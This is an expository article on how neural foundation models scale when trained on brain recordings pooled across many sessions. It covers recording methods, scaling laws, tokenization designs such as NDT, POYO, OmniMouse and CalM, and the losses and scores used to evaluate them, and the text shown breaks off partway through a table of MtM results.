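# How neural foundation models scale when trained across many recording sessions

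## Brain recordings, pretrained models and scaling curves

A neural foundation model is a large artificial neural network trained on brain recordings from many sessions, usually from many animals or people, so that researchers can adapt it to a new recording with little extra data. The approach comes from language modeling, where larger models and more text have lowered prediction error along smooth, predictable curves. Whether brain recordings produce similar curves is still an open question, and the answer depends partly on what a recording contains.

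### What a session yields

A session is one continuous recording from one animal or person, with its own set of recorded neurons. Most data with single-neuron resolution come from two techniques.

The first uses electrodes. Neurons signal to one another with spikes, voltage pulses about a millisecond long, and an electrode in the tissue picks up the spikes of nearby cells. The standard instrument in mice is the Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle that records 384 channels at once. A channel is the signal from one electrode and may mix the spikes of several neurons, so spike-sorting software groups the spikes by waveform shape and attributes each group to a "unit", ideally a single cell. Spike sorting requires at least 20,000 samples per second (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021, *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*), and it still misses some spikes and assigns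 others to the wrong unit.

How many neurons a probe captures depends heavily on how strict one is about this. For the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium, 12 laboratories in Europe and the USA inserted 699 probes into 139 mice that were all performing the same visual decision task. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report an average of 889 units per probe, of which only 108 passed their quality checks as well-isolated neurons. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so a typical session with two probes gives clean signals from about three in every million. Newer hardware helps: Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, used two probes with 1,536 channels each and averaged 1,139 units per session, against 285 when they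 thinned the same data to imitate a standard probe. (Their criterion for a good unit differs from the consortium's, so 1,139 and 108 are not like for like.)

The second technique is calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers breed or infect animals to make their neurons carry a protein that glows brighter as calcium rises, and they film the glow through a microscope. The signal is indirect and slow. Most studies capture between 1 and 30 frames per second, and the glow outlasts the spikes that caused it. The signal is also nonlinear. Siegle and colleagues report that a burst of spikes can produce a response ten times larger than isolated spikes do, whereas an electrode recording would simply give the spike count. Ordinary two-photon microscopes can image less than a millimeter deep, which in a mouse means mostly cortex.

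Calcium imaging can record far more neurons at once than electrodes can. *FACED 2.0*, a fast microscope, recorded calcium activity from more than 14,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the current frontier at about one million cortical neurons in a mouse for calcium imaging and several thousand for electrodes. No method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-spike resolution.

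The two techniques also sample different cells. Siegle and colleagues compared 11,030 neurons from electrode recordings with 41,578 from imaging, all from the visual cortex of mice that saw the same stimuli under closely matched conditions. The neurons' preferred stimuli were similar in both datasets, but a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, and the responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data. Electrode recordings overrepresent very active cells and tend to miss or merge the quiet ones, while calcium indicators exaggerate bursts. Datasets that pool the two kinds of recording therefore contain both biases.

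### Why sessions do not stack like text

Text is easy to pool because every document uses the same symbols. A language model can use one vocabulary of some fifty thousand word fragments for both a novel and a web page. A brain recording, by contrast, is like a table with one row per neuron and one column per slice of time. Row 12 is usually a different cell in each session, perhaps in a different brain region, and the tables rarely have the same number of rows.

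Neurons cannot be matched across animals, because a mammal's neurons have no individual counterparts in another brain. The recorded regions also differ. The modeling study *Inpainting the Neural Picture* used one session from each of 20 of the consortium's mice and examined eight brain areas, but each session covered only three to seven of them. Within one animal, a microscope can return to the same cells over many days, though the overlap is still partial. The MICrONS project, which imaged a single mouse's visual cortex in unusual detail, recorded 115,372 units across 14 scans, or roughly 8,200 per scan. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* estimates that these units correspond to 75,909 distinct neurons, so about a third of them were repeats.

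For a long time, researchers usually fit a separate model to each session. That limits each model to one session's data, which in the experiments that Siegle and colleagues compared meant one hour for imaging and three hours for electrodes. Pooling sessions requires a network that accepts a different set of neurons each time. This depends largely on tokenization, the way a recording is divided into units of input, which the next section covers.

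### Transformers, pretraining and fine-tuning

Most neural foundation models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, each represented as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention weights the other tokens by their relevance to each token, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that token's representation. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. The same parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) apply at every position, so the input length can vary without any change to the network. This is a large practical advantage for recordings with varying numbers of neurons.

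Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, and it uses the pooled data. Language models are pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text, which requires no human labels. Models of brain recordings are pretrained to fill in a hidden part of a recording or predict its future, though some groups train them to predict behavior instead. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. In language modeling, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.69, for example, means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 18 percent.

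Fine-tuning means training the pretrained model further on the session or task of interest. Researchers hope that the parameters shared across all sessions already capture regularities common to many brains, so that the model can learn the rest from a short stretch of the new recording. If this works, a laboratory with twenty minutes of data from one animal can benefit from hundreds of hours that other laboratories collected.

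### Scaling laws

A scaling curve plots performance against the amount of data, parameters or computation. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve, and the most widely used one is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, in tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because the next token is never fully predictable from what came before. A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^b is the loss added by having finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Their sum, L − E, is the reducible loss.

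Suppose the model is so large that the parameter term is negligible, and that b = 0.1. Doubling the data then multiplies the data penalty by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, so each doubling removes about 7 percent of the reducible loss. If the floor and the initial data penalty are both 1, the loss falls from 2 to 1.93 after one doubling and to 1.87 after two. Reaching 1.5, halfway to the floor, takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much data. On a plot with a linear horizontal axis, progress appears to have stopped, even though the curve has no dramatic slowdown at any point.

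The formula also predicts that loss can flatten above the floor E. If D stays fixed while N grows, the loss approaches E + B/D^b. The model is then data-limited, so improving it takes more data rather than more parameters. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) describes data and parameters as bottlenecks for each other, with a plateau whenever either is in short supply. A flat curve alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has reached the floor, is limited by data, or is limited by parameters. Distinguishing these cases requires varying data and model size together.

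Neuroscientists took the idea from two sets of experiments on language. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data was the only constraint, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.095, close to the exponent in the worked example. They fitted no floor, although they noted that the curves must eventually flatten. They also concluded that extra computation should go mostly into larger models, so that ten times the computation would be used to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

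That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, fitted the formula with the floor, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier study had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of training steps shrinks over time, for all its runs. A model measured partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on modest amounts of data looked less effective than it is. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better on a wide range of tasks.

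The rule of equal proportions follows from the formula. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so under a fixed budget, increasing N means decreasing D. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives a best model size that grows as the budget to the power b/(a + b). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the full derivation. When a and b are nearly equal, that power is about one half, and the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with scale. For Chinchilla, the ratio was 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimizes training loss for a fixed budget; developers often train small models on far more data because small models are cheaper to run.

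The fitted constants were less reliable than the rule. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the same formula. The data exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.37 and the loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82. They traced the discrepancies to rounding and to an optimizer that had stopped too early.

| Data exponent b | Source | Removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve it |
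|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | Kaplan and colleagues (whole loss, no floor) | 6% | about 1,500 times |
| 0.285 | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded (data penalty) | 18% | about 11 times |
| 0.366 | Besiroglu and colleagues (data penalty) | 22% | about 7 times |

The first row is not directly comparable with the other two because its formula has no floor, so it can only express flattening through a smaller exponent. The lower two rows use the same formula and largely the same data. For a model of Chinchilla's size, they predict nearly the same total loss, 1.92 and 1.97, but their estimates of how much of it more data could remove differ by almost a factor of two, at 0.14 and 0.075. Fits can therefore agree closely on the loss and still disagree on how much is left to gain, even when they are based on hundreds of training runs, which neuroscience studies rarely have.

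The case for expecting similar curves from brain recordings rests mostly on analogy so far. The Transmitter's *Accepting "the bitter lesson" and embracing the brain's complexity* argues for large models and pooled, standardized recordings on the grounds that general methods at scale have beaten hand-built ones across AI, and that neural data has no obvious reason to be an exception. Work by Maloney and colleagues suggests some caution, because in their simplified mathematical model, power laws appear only when the data has a particular statistical structure, and they break down once the amount of data or the number of parameters exceeds the number of underlying factors that generated the data. Language evidently has the right structure over a very wide range, but whether recordings of a few hundred neurons in a mouse turning a wheel also have it needs to be measured.

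### Why the amount of data matters

Studying these curves could lead to better decoders for paralyzed patients and better models of the visual system. More speculatively, it could also help with AI safety. Whole brain emulation would reproduce a brain in software, traditionally from a map of its wiring. Low-fidelity emulation would instead train a network to reproduce large recordings of brain activity and behavior. Rao (2024) reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* that advocates hope to use this approach to build human-like, and therefore more easily aligned, AI with current machine-learning tools and soon enough to matter. Workshop participants' ballpark guesses were $20 million and four years for a mouse, and $1–2 billion and seven years for a human.

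Zanichelli and colleagues would call the result a simulation, because it matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. They compare it to a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the author's style but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. Advocates can reply that neural recordings carry far more information than a diary does. The scaling exponent bears on how much more they carry and how much is enough. A lack of data is the first risk on the workshop's list for the low-fidelity route. If the first recordings get a model only halfway to usefulness, it would need seven times as many hours with an exponent of 0.37, and a thousand times as many with an exponent of 0.1.

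## How one model reads recordings of different neurons

Training one model on many sessions requires choosing what a token represents and how to distinguish the neurons. A token can be the activity of all the recorded neurons at one moment, a group of channels, a single spike, or a short stretch of one neuron's signal. The neurons must be distinguished because the same row can represent different neurons in different recordings. Many designs use identity embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned for each neuron, session or animal. These work, but the model needs new ones for every new recording.

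To compare the designs, suppose electrodes record 100 neurons for one second, and each neuron fires five spikes. Dividing that second into 20-millisecond bins, a common choice, gives a table of spike counts with 100 rows and 50 columns. At least 90 percent of its 5,000 cells are zero.

### One vector per time bin

The first Neural Data Transformer, now usually called NDT1, worked on one session at a time. Ye and Pandarinath (2021), in *Representation learning for neural population activity with Neural Data Transformers*, tested it on a recording of 202 neurons from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey that made 2,296 reaches. They divided the 700 milliseconds around each movement into 10-millisecond bins and counted each neuron's spikes in every bin. A token was the list of 202 counts from one bin, so each reach became a sequence of 70 tokens. The network learned by reconstructing tokens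 that the researchers had blanked out.

The transformer's main attraction was speed. It processes all the time bins together, while earlier networks of comparable accuracy processed them one by one. NDT1 estimated firing rates in 3.9 milliseconds, compared with 26 for the leading recurrent model. This difference matters for a prosthesis that has to respond in real time.

The format is also compact. In 20-millisecond bins, the example second becomes 50 tokens, and adding neurons increases the length of the tokens, not their number. But the network's input weights depend on the order of the rows. Weight 12 always multiplies the count of neuron 12, so a session with 180 neurons doesn't fit, and another session with 202 would fit but would be read with weights learned for different neurons. Each new session therefore requires a new model, trained from scratch.

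One of two workarounds was "stitching", which gives each session its own input layer to convert its neurons into a common set of dimensions, and its own output layer to convert them back. In *Neural Data Transformer 2*, Ye, Collinger and colleagues (2023) warn that even simple layers of this kind add thousands of parameters per session. For example, an input layer from 100 neurons to 128 dimensions has 12,800 weights, but a session with a paralyzed patient may contain only a few dozen trials to fit them on. Stitching did poorly in their tests, though they note that it had worked better elsewhere, on tasks with more repetitive movements.

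The other workaround is to skip spike sorting and use raw channels. An implanted array has the same electrodes every day, so each one keeps its place in the table, even though the neurons near it change over time. This is practical for a single patient, but it doesn't match one person's electrodes to another's.

### Patches of channels

NDT2 removes the fixed input size by cutting each column into patches. Each token covers a patch of 16 to 32 channels for 20 milliseconds, so a session with more channels produces more patches. If the last patch is incomplete, zeros fill the gap.

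The patch size is a compromise to limit the computation needed for attention, which compares every token with every other and so grows with the square of their number. With one token per channel and bin, 2.5 seconds from 100 channels would produce 12,500 tokens and about 156 million pairs. Patches of 32 channels reduce this to 500 tokens and 250,000 pairs. Ye and colleagues had enough graphics memory for about 2,000 tokens.

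The idea of grouping rows of a recording into patches comes from image models, which divide a picture into squares. The analogy is loose because neighboring pixels usually belong to the same object, while neighboring rows may come from quite different places in the cortex, and the grouping changes from one dataset to the next.

NDT2 uses three kinds of context token, for the session, the subject and the task, but does not label individual neurons. Each token is a learned vector in the input sequence that lets the network adjust its processing to the recording as a whole. Training converged faster with these tokens, but the final loss improved only modestly, so most of the adjustment to a new set of neurons has to come from fine-tuning.

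For a new session, the researchers pad the channels to a whole number of patches, supply the context tokens, and fine-tune the entire network. The first round of tuning needs only neural activity, so the patient doesn't have to perform a calibration task, though labeled movements can help further. In pilot trials with a person controlling a cursor, tuning took less than five minutes. With the same implant, the model could also run on a new day without tuning, though it performed worse.

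Its successor, NDT3, extends the scheme to behavior. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) wanted one model for many people, animals and kinds of movement. The *NDT3 Cosyne Poster* describes a format with one token per 32 channels in each 20-millisecond bin, plus one token for each dimension of behavior. A cursor that moves in two dimensions needs two behavior tokens per time step, and a two-handed task with four dimensions needs four. Differences between laboratories in the number of channels or behavior dimensions therefore become differences in sequence length, which transformers handle easily. NDT3 leaves the identity of each neuron as ambiguous as it was in NDT2.

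### One token per spike

*A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (Azabou, Arora and colleagues, 2023) introduces POYO, which turns each spike into its own token instead of using the table. Each token contains the spike's time and a unit embedding, a list of 128 learned numbers for the unit that fired. All tokens from one unit share the same embedding and differ only in time, so the embedding has to hold whatever the model learns about that unit in particular, such as the direction of movement it responds to.

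The example second becomes 500 tokens, one per spike. Silent moments cost nothing, and the timing stays exact, because there are no bins to round it to. A large population can still produce thousands of spikes per second, too many for every spike to attend to every other, so POYO first compresses them by cross-attention:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The queries Q come from 512 "latent" tokens, whose starting values the model learns during training. The keys K and values V come from the spikes, and d is the length of each query and key. The model compares each latent's query with every spike's key, uses the softmax to turn the similarities into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the spikes' values. With M spikes, this requires 512 × M comparisons rather than M². Every later layer processes only the 512 latents, so the amount of computation in those layers does not depend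 on how many neurons the electrodes recorded.

The output works in a similar way. To estimate the hand's velocity at a given moment, the model uses a query that combines a timestamp with a learned session embedding, and retrieves the answer from the latents through cross-attention. The session embedding accounts for differences in equipment and procedure. Since a query can specify any moment, the laboratories do not need to record behavior at the same rate. The rates in the pooled data ranged from 100 to 1,000 samples per second.

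For a new session, Azabou and colleagues freeze the trained network and add one embedding for each new unit and one for the session. They then fit only these embeddings by gradient descent, a procedure they call unit identification. A session with 100 units adds 101 vectors, or 12,928 numbers. Fitting them also requires some recorded behavior, because POYO learns by reducing its error in decoding movement.

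This takes at least as many parameters as the input layer in the stitching example. That layer also learns one vector per neuron, but it sums the vectors within each bin before attention begins. POYO keeps the spikes separate, so attention can weight each one by its context. Two neurons with similar roles in different animals can also get similar embeddings, and the frozen network would then treat them alike.

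### One token per neuron and stretch of time

Calcium imaging produces a continuous trace for each neuron, with no separate spikes to turn into tokens. In POYO+, the 2025 successor to POYO, each token instead represents one neuron's activity over a short stretch of time. POYO+ keeps POYO's learned embeddings and cross-attention, and can also decode categories, such as the orientation of a pattern on a screen. Its training data included about 100,000 neurons.

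*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) adopted this format for a much larger dataset, with more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice. Each training example covers two seconds of activity from 4,096 neurons, resampled to 30 values per second. Each token holds ten consecutive values from one neuron, and a new token starts every five values, which gives 11 tokens per neuron and about 45,000 per example. Cross-attention compresses the unmasked tokens into at most 4,096 latents, and later layers combine these with features from the video the mouse was watching.

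Every token carries the sum of three identity embeddings, for the neuron, the session and the animal. To predict a neuron whose activity is hidden, the model uses that neuron's embeddings as a query to retrieve the activity from the latents, so a neuron without an embedding can't be an input or a target. For new mice, Willeke and colleagues tried training only the neuron-specific parameters, with the shared network frozen, and also tried training everything. Both versions beat the previous record in a public competition with data from ten mice.

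In *CalM*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that calcium signals have a stereotyped shape, with a fast rise and a slow decay, so a limited set of patterns should describe most of them. They first train a quantizer to turn each neuron's trace into a sequence of tokens. An encoder network cuts the trace into short windows and converts each window into a vector. The quantizer then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and the number of that entry is the token. A decoder network learns to rebuild the trace from the sequence of entries, which forces the codebook to cover the shapes that occur in the recordings.

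This gives calcium recordings something like the shared vocabulary of text. A transformer then learns to predict each neuron's next token, using the same cross-entropy loss as a language model. It alternates between attention across neurons within a time step and attention across past time steps within a neuron. For N neurons and T steps, this requires roughly T × N² + N × T² comparisons, compared with N² × T² for full attention. With 1,000 neurons and 20 steps, that is about 20 times fewer comparisons.

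Xu and colleagues applied the codebook to new datasets without retraining it. But its tokens describe only a neuron's activity, and the same token can mean quite different things for neurons with different roles. CalM therefore also learns an embedding for each neuron and session, and its behavior decoder has separate weights for each neuron. These embeddings and weights must be fitted for each new session.

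### What identity embeddings cost

The number of identity embeddings grows with the number of neurons in the training data, and in OmniMouse they outnumber everything else. Willeke and colleagues trained five model sizes, all with the same neuron, session and animal parameters:

| OmniMouse version | Shared transformer layers | All shared parameters | Neuron, session and animal parameters | Identity share of the sum |
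|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.7 million | 6 million | 779 million | 99% |
| 5M | 5.1 million | 10.4 million | 779 million | 99% |
| 20M | 19.1 million | 29.1 million | 779 million | 96% |
| 80M | 88 million | 115 million | 779 million | 87% |
| 300M | 308 million | 348 million | 779 million | 69% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the sum of the two columns before it, because the published totals for the two smallest models are about 100 million higher than that sum.

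Each neuron has about 340 identity parameters on average. Every added session brings thousands of new embedding rows, and each row is generally trained on that session alone. A language model's vocabulary also takes up many parameters, but it doesn't grow with the amount of training text, and common words recur across documents. Willeke and colleagues list the growth in identity parameters as one of the model's limitations. They reduce its effect during training by having each processor store the embeddings for its own group of sessions and synchronizing only the shared weights across processors.

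The table also complicates the scaling formula, where N is the number of parameters. From the smallest version to the largest, the shared transformer layers grow about 180-fold, but the whole model grows only 1.4-fold. If the curve flattens as model size increases, that is evidence about the shared network, because the capacity for describing individual neurons stays the same. Adding sessions also complicates the formula, because it increases the data and the number of identity parameters together.

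A toy case in *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* suggests a limit on how far a better design could remove the need for fitting to a new session. In it, a recording contains two noisy neurons, one that fires for leftward movement and one that fires for rightward movement. No number of other recordings can reveal which is which, so some information has to come from the session itself. Real populations are a little easier, because hundreds of neurons have patterns of joint activity that may hint at their roles. A 2025 method called SPINT uses this to infer an identity for each unit from unlabeled trials of the new session.

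### Tokenizers that work across sessions

In most of these models, the tokenizer is the first layer and trains with the rest of the network. D'Agostino, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers*, asked whether a tokenizer could instead be a separate, reusable component, as it is in language models. They trained tokenizers to compress and reconstruct spikes, then froze the tokenizers and measured how useful the tokens were for other purposes. Their benchmark has ten public datasets from mice, macaques and ferrets.

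On datasets they had not been trained on, 47 tokenizers kept an average of 84 percent of their reconstruction quality. The most reliable design compressed 100 milliseconds of one neuron's spikes into a continuous vector. POYO decoded monkeys' movements about as well when this frozen tokenizer replaced its input layer. One-second tokens reconstructed spikes much worse. Discrete codebooks like CalM's were harder to train and scored lower on most measures, possibly because spikes lack the smooth, repetitive shape of calcium signals.

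However, a tokenizer could allow good reconstruction and still produce tokens that were hard to use. One tokenizer multiplied the data by a fixed random matrix. A decoder could recover the spikes from its tokens almost as well as from those of the best learned tokenizers. POYO's flexible network could also decode movement from them, but a simple linear readout recovered little. Single-neuron tokenizers also leave the identity problem to the next stage, which may still need to learn unit embeddings for each new population.

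*Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* (Bae and Cha, October 2026) proposed dropping neuron and session embeddings. Its method, Tokenization with States, uses task events to split each trial into three states: before the stimulus appears, between the stimulus and the animal's first movement, and after movement begins. For each state, it averages every neuron's activity over time, passes the averages through an encoder that all neurons share, and combines the results by attention into two vectors. Each trial becomes six tokens, however many neurons were recorded, and shuffling the neurons doesn't change the tokens.

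A new session requires only the event times and enough unlabeled activity to standardize each neuron's firing. Bae and Cha tested this on 53 held-out mouse sessions from the International Brain Laboratory. They fitted a linear readout on other sessions and applied it to each held-out session without any further fitting. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best version scored 0.57 at detecting whether the mouse moved. A method that rotates each session's main activity patterns onto a common template scored 0.35, and a stripped-down POYO tokenizer without identity embeddings scored 0.30.

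The full POYO model scored zero, even though its pretraining had included these sessions and it decodes movement well in other studies. Two other published models also scored zero, although Bae and Cha had fitted them to each session separately. The zeros may therefore reflect the training setup or the scoring as much as the tokens.

The movement test has a more basic problem. The tokenizer receives the time of the first movement as an input, and that time alone, without any neural data, scores 0.91. When the researchers put the boundaries at a fixed or random time instead, the tokenizer's score fell 62 to 70 percent from the headline result, though it stayed above chance. A cleaner test was to predict the direction of monkeys' reaches, which the event times don't reveal. A tokenizer trained only on mice, with a new linear readout, scored 0.23, against 0.01 for the event times alone.

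The method also stayed near chance on the mouse's choice, at 0.04. Bae and Cha had predicted this. Movement and arousal affect a large share of neurons in similar ways, so a model can detect them from almost any sample of neurons, whereas the pattern that signals a choice differs from session to session. As in the two-neuron problem, a model without neuron identities can read what most neurons have in common but not what depends on knowing which neuron is which. The method also needs a task with recorded events, so it can't be used on sleep or free behavior without changes.

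### Why token counts mislead

Papers in this field often report the size of their training data in tokens, as language-model papers do. But the same second of activity can be 50 tokens or 5,000, depending on how the model defines a token. The table below applies four definitions to the example of 100 neurons that each fire five spikes per second.

| Dataset | What counts as one token | Tokens in the example second | Reported size |
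|---|---|---|---|
| NDT3 | 32 channels for 20 ms | 200 | about 1 billion |
| POYO | one spike | 500 | about 1 billion |
| OmniMouse | one calcium sample from one neuron | 600 to 1,400 | more than 150 billion |
| The Neural Pile | one neuron for 20 ms | 5,000 | 476 billion |

NDT3 and POYO have nearly the same token count, but NDT3's tokens come from about 1,750 hours of recordings (2,000 in the poster) and POYO's from just over 100. Even within POYO's data, token count is a poor measure of variety. Nine sessions from one source contributed 706 million spikes, while 117 sessions from another contributed 143 million.

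OmniMouse's total of 150 billion tokens looks much larger than either, but it counts calcium samples at the original imaging rate, not the longer chunks that the transformer processes. Dividing it by 2.3 million neurons gives about 65,000 samples per neuron. At 6 to 14 samples per second, that is roughly one to three hours of recording each. (These are rough estimates from the published totals; Willeke and colleagues do not report them.) The dataset therefore covers a great many neurons, with a short recording of each.

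*The Neural Pile* has the largest token count. This collection of public spike recordings had 441 billion tokens from rodents and 34 billion from primates, and has since grown to about 493 billion in total. In its two code repositories, eminorhan's *neural-pile-rodent* and *neural-pile-primate*, a token is one neuron in one time bin, usually of 20 milliseconds. Most of the tokens are zeros. The project also released baseline models with 8 billion parameters, which can read 131,000 tokens at once, or only about five seconds of a session with 500 neurons.

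Converting the token counts to neuron-hours changes the ranking. In the Neural Pile, an hour of recording from one neuron produces 180,000 tokens, so its 476 billion tokens correspond to about 2.6 million neuron-hours. By the same calculation, OmniMouse has between 3 and 7 million neuron-hours, from less than a third as many tokens. NDT3 has roughly 175,000 channel-hours, assuming about 100 channels per recording.

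Neuron-hours are easier to compare, but counting them gives the same weight to an hour of slow calcium imaging as to an hour of precisely timed spikes, and to a thousand neurons that fire together as to a thousand independent ones. Plain hours have a similar flaw. When Ye and colleagues described NDT2, they noted that one dataset may contain far more behavior per hour than another, particularly if the animal rests for long periods, and they preferred to count experimental trials. Trials also vary, and can be anything from a half-second reach to a long run through a maze. Comparisons are safest within a single study, because the added data is at least of the same kind.

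## What the models predict and how they are scored

The vertical axis of a scaling curve is a prediction score, so the curve's shape depends on the task and scoring method as well as the data. As sessions are added, the same model can keep improving on one task but stop improving on another.

### Training tasks

The most common task is to hide part of a recording and train the model to fill it in. What the model learns depends on which part is hidden. If all the neurons are hidden for a few time steps, the model can interpolate from the activity before and after. If some neurons are hidden for the whole trial, it can't interpolate over time and has to learn which neurons tend to fire together. Predicting hidden neurons from others at the same moment is usually called co-smoothing. If a whole brain region is hidden, the model has to rely on relationships between regions.

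The filled-in activity can be more useful than the original spikes. In *Inferring Population Dynamics in Macaque Cortex*, Meghanath, Jimenez and Makin (2023) trained networks to infer the firing rates of neurons in monkey cortex. In one reaching dataset, a linear readout from raw spike counts in single 5-millisecond bins explained only 9 percent of the variance in hand velocity. Smoothing the counts over time raised this to 62 percent, and using the networks' inferred rates raised it to 87–90 percent, even though the networks' input left out about a quarter of the neurons.

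Forecasting hides only future activity from the model. The horizon differs between studies, from 200 milliseconds in the MtM model described below to one second in OmniMouse, so their scores are not comparable. Scores also depend on which part of a session is used for testing. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on the International Brain Laboratory's recordings, first tried training on the early part of each session and testing on the last part. Scores for forecasting and co-smoothing dropped sharply between the validation and test data, probably because the probes had drifted and the sorted units no longer matched the same cells. The benchmark switched to alternating five-minute blocks, which give steadier scores but are a weaker test of whether a model copes with drift.

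Behavior decoding predicts movements or choices from neural activity. It requires recorded behavior, and some behaviors provide very little to learn from. A mouse's choice, for example, is one binary label per trial. When Andre and colleagues pretrained POYO+ on eight behaviors at once, the model began to overfit the choices around its third pass through the data, so they gave choice a hundredth of the weight of the movement tasks.

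Stimulus encoding does the reverse, predicting neural activity from what the animal sees. OmniMouse receives two seconds of video and predicts the neural activity during the final second. In work on the International Brain Laboratory's recordings, "encoding" usually means predicting activity from the animal's movements and the state of the task instead.

One model can train on all of these tasks if researchers vary which data they hide from it. Willeke and colleagues trained OmniMouse with 119 combinations of visible and hidden video, behavior and neural activity.

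### Loss functions

Spike counts are small whole numbers, so most models predict an expected count for each time bin and use the Poisson loss:

loss = λ − n ln λ + ln(n!)

Here λ is the predicted count and n is the actual count. The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so it doesn't affect training.

Suppose a neuron fires once in a 20-millisecond bin. A prediction of 0.1 spikes gives a loss of 0.1 + 2.30 = 2.40, and a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. If the neuron stays silent, the losses are 0.1 and 0.5. The higher prediction lowers the loss by 1.21 when there is a spike and raises it by 0.40 when there isn't, so it is better if the chance of a spike is above about 25 percent.

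For continuous behavior, the usual loss is the squared error. If a mouse turns its wheel at 2.0 radians per second and the model predicts 1.5, the loss is 0.25. For categories such as left or right, models use the same cross-entropy loss as language models.

These losses have different units, so training a model to predict both activity and behavior requires weighting the losses to balance them. Willeke and colleagues multiplied the behavior loss by 0.1 to put it on the same scale as the Poisson loss. The combined loss is hard to interpret, which is one reason to report a separate score for each task.

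### Scores

Bits per spike measures how much better a model predicts spikes than a baseline that always predicts the neuron's average rate:

bits per spike = (L_mean − L_model) / (S ln 2)

L_mean and L_model are the total Poisson losses of the baseline and the model, and S is the number of spikes. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits.

The example neuron from the previous section fires five spikes in 50 bins, and four of them fall in ten bins around a movement. The baseline predicts 0.1 spikes in every bin, for a total loss of 16.5. A model that predicts 0.4 in each of those ten bins and 0.025 in each of the other 40 has a loss of 12.4. The improvement of 4.16, divided by 5 × 0.693, is 1.2 bits per spike. A score of zero means the model is no better than the average rate, and a negative score means it is worse.

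Andre and colleagues also report the fraction of deviance explained, which is the same improvement divided by the improvement of a hypothetical model that predicts every count exactly. In the example, the hypothetical model would have a loss of 5, so the fraction is 4.16/11.5, or 0.36. If 0.4 and 0.025 were the neuron's true rates, no model could score much higher on average, because which bins the spikes landed in would depend on chance.

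R-squared is the equivalent for continuous behavior:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

If the true speeds are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. Some studies subtract the average trial first, so that a model can't score well just by predicting the average trial. This makes the test harder, and the results are not comparable with ordinary R².

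Single-trial correlation is the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded activity, computed without averaging over repeated trials. It doesn't depend on scale, so predictions that are all double the recorded activity can still score a perfect 1. Willeke and colleagues use it for all of OmniMouse's tasks.

### MtM

Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe MtM (multi-task masking) in their 2024 paper, *Towards a "universal translator" for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution*. They trained the model on recordings of 26,376 neurons from 39 of the International Brain Laboratory's mice, with one session per mouse. The probes all targeted the same five brain regions.

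Earlier models of this type, such as NDT1, hid random time steps. MtM alternates between four schemes. One hides future activity and another hides random neurons. The other two hide neurons in one region, which the model must predict either from the rest of that region or from other regions. A learned "prompt" token indicates which scheme is in use. To test the schemes, Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture on a single session with each one. The scores are in bits per spike.

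| Hidden during training | Score on missing neurons | Score on the future | Score on a region, from itself | Score on a region, from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random time steps | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.20 | 0.57 |
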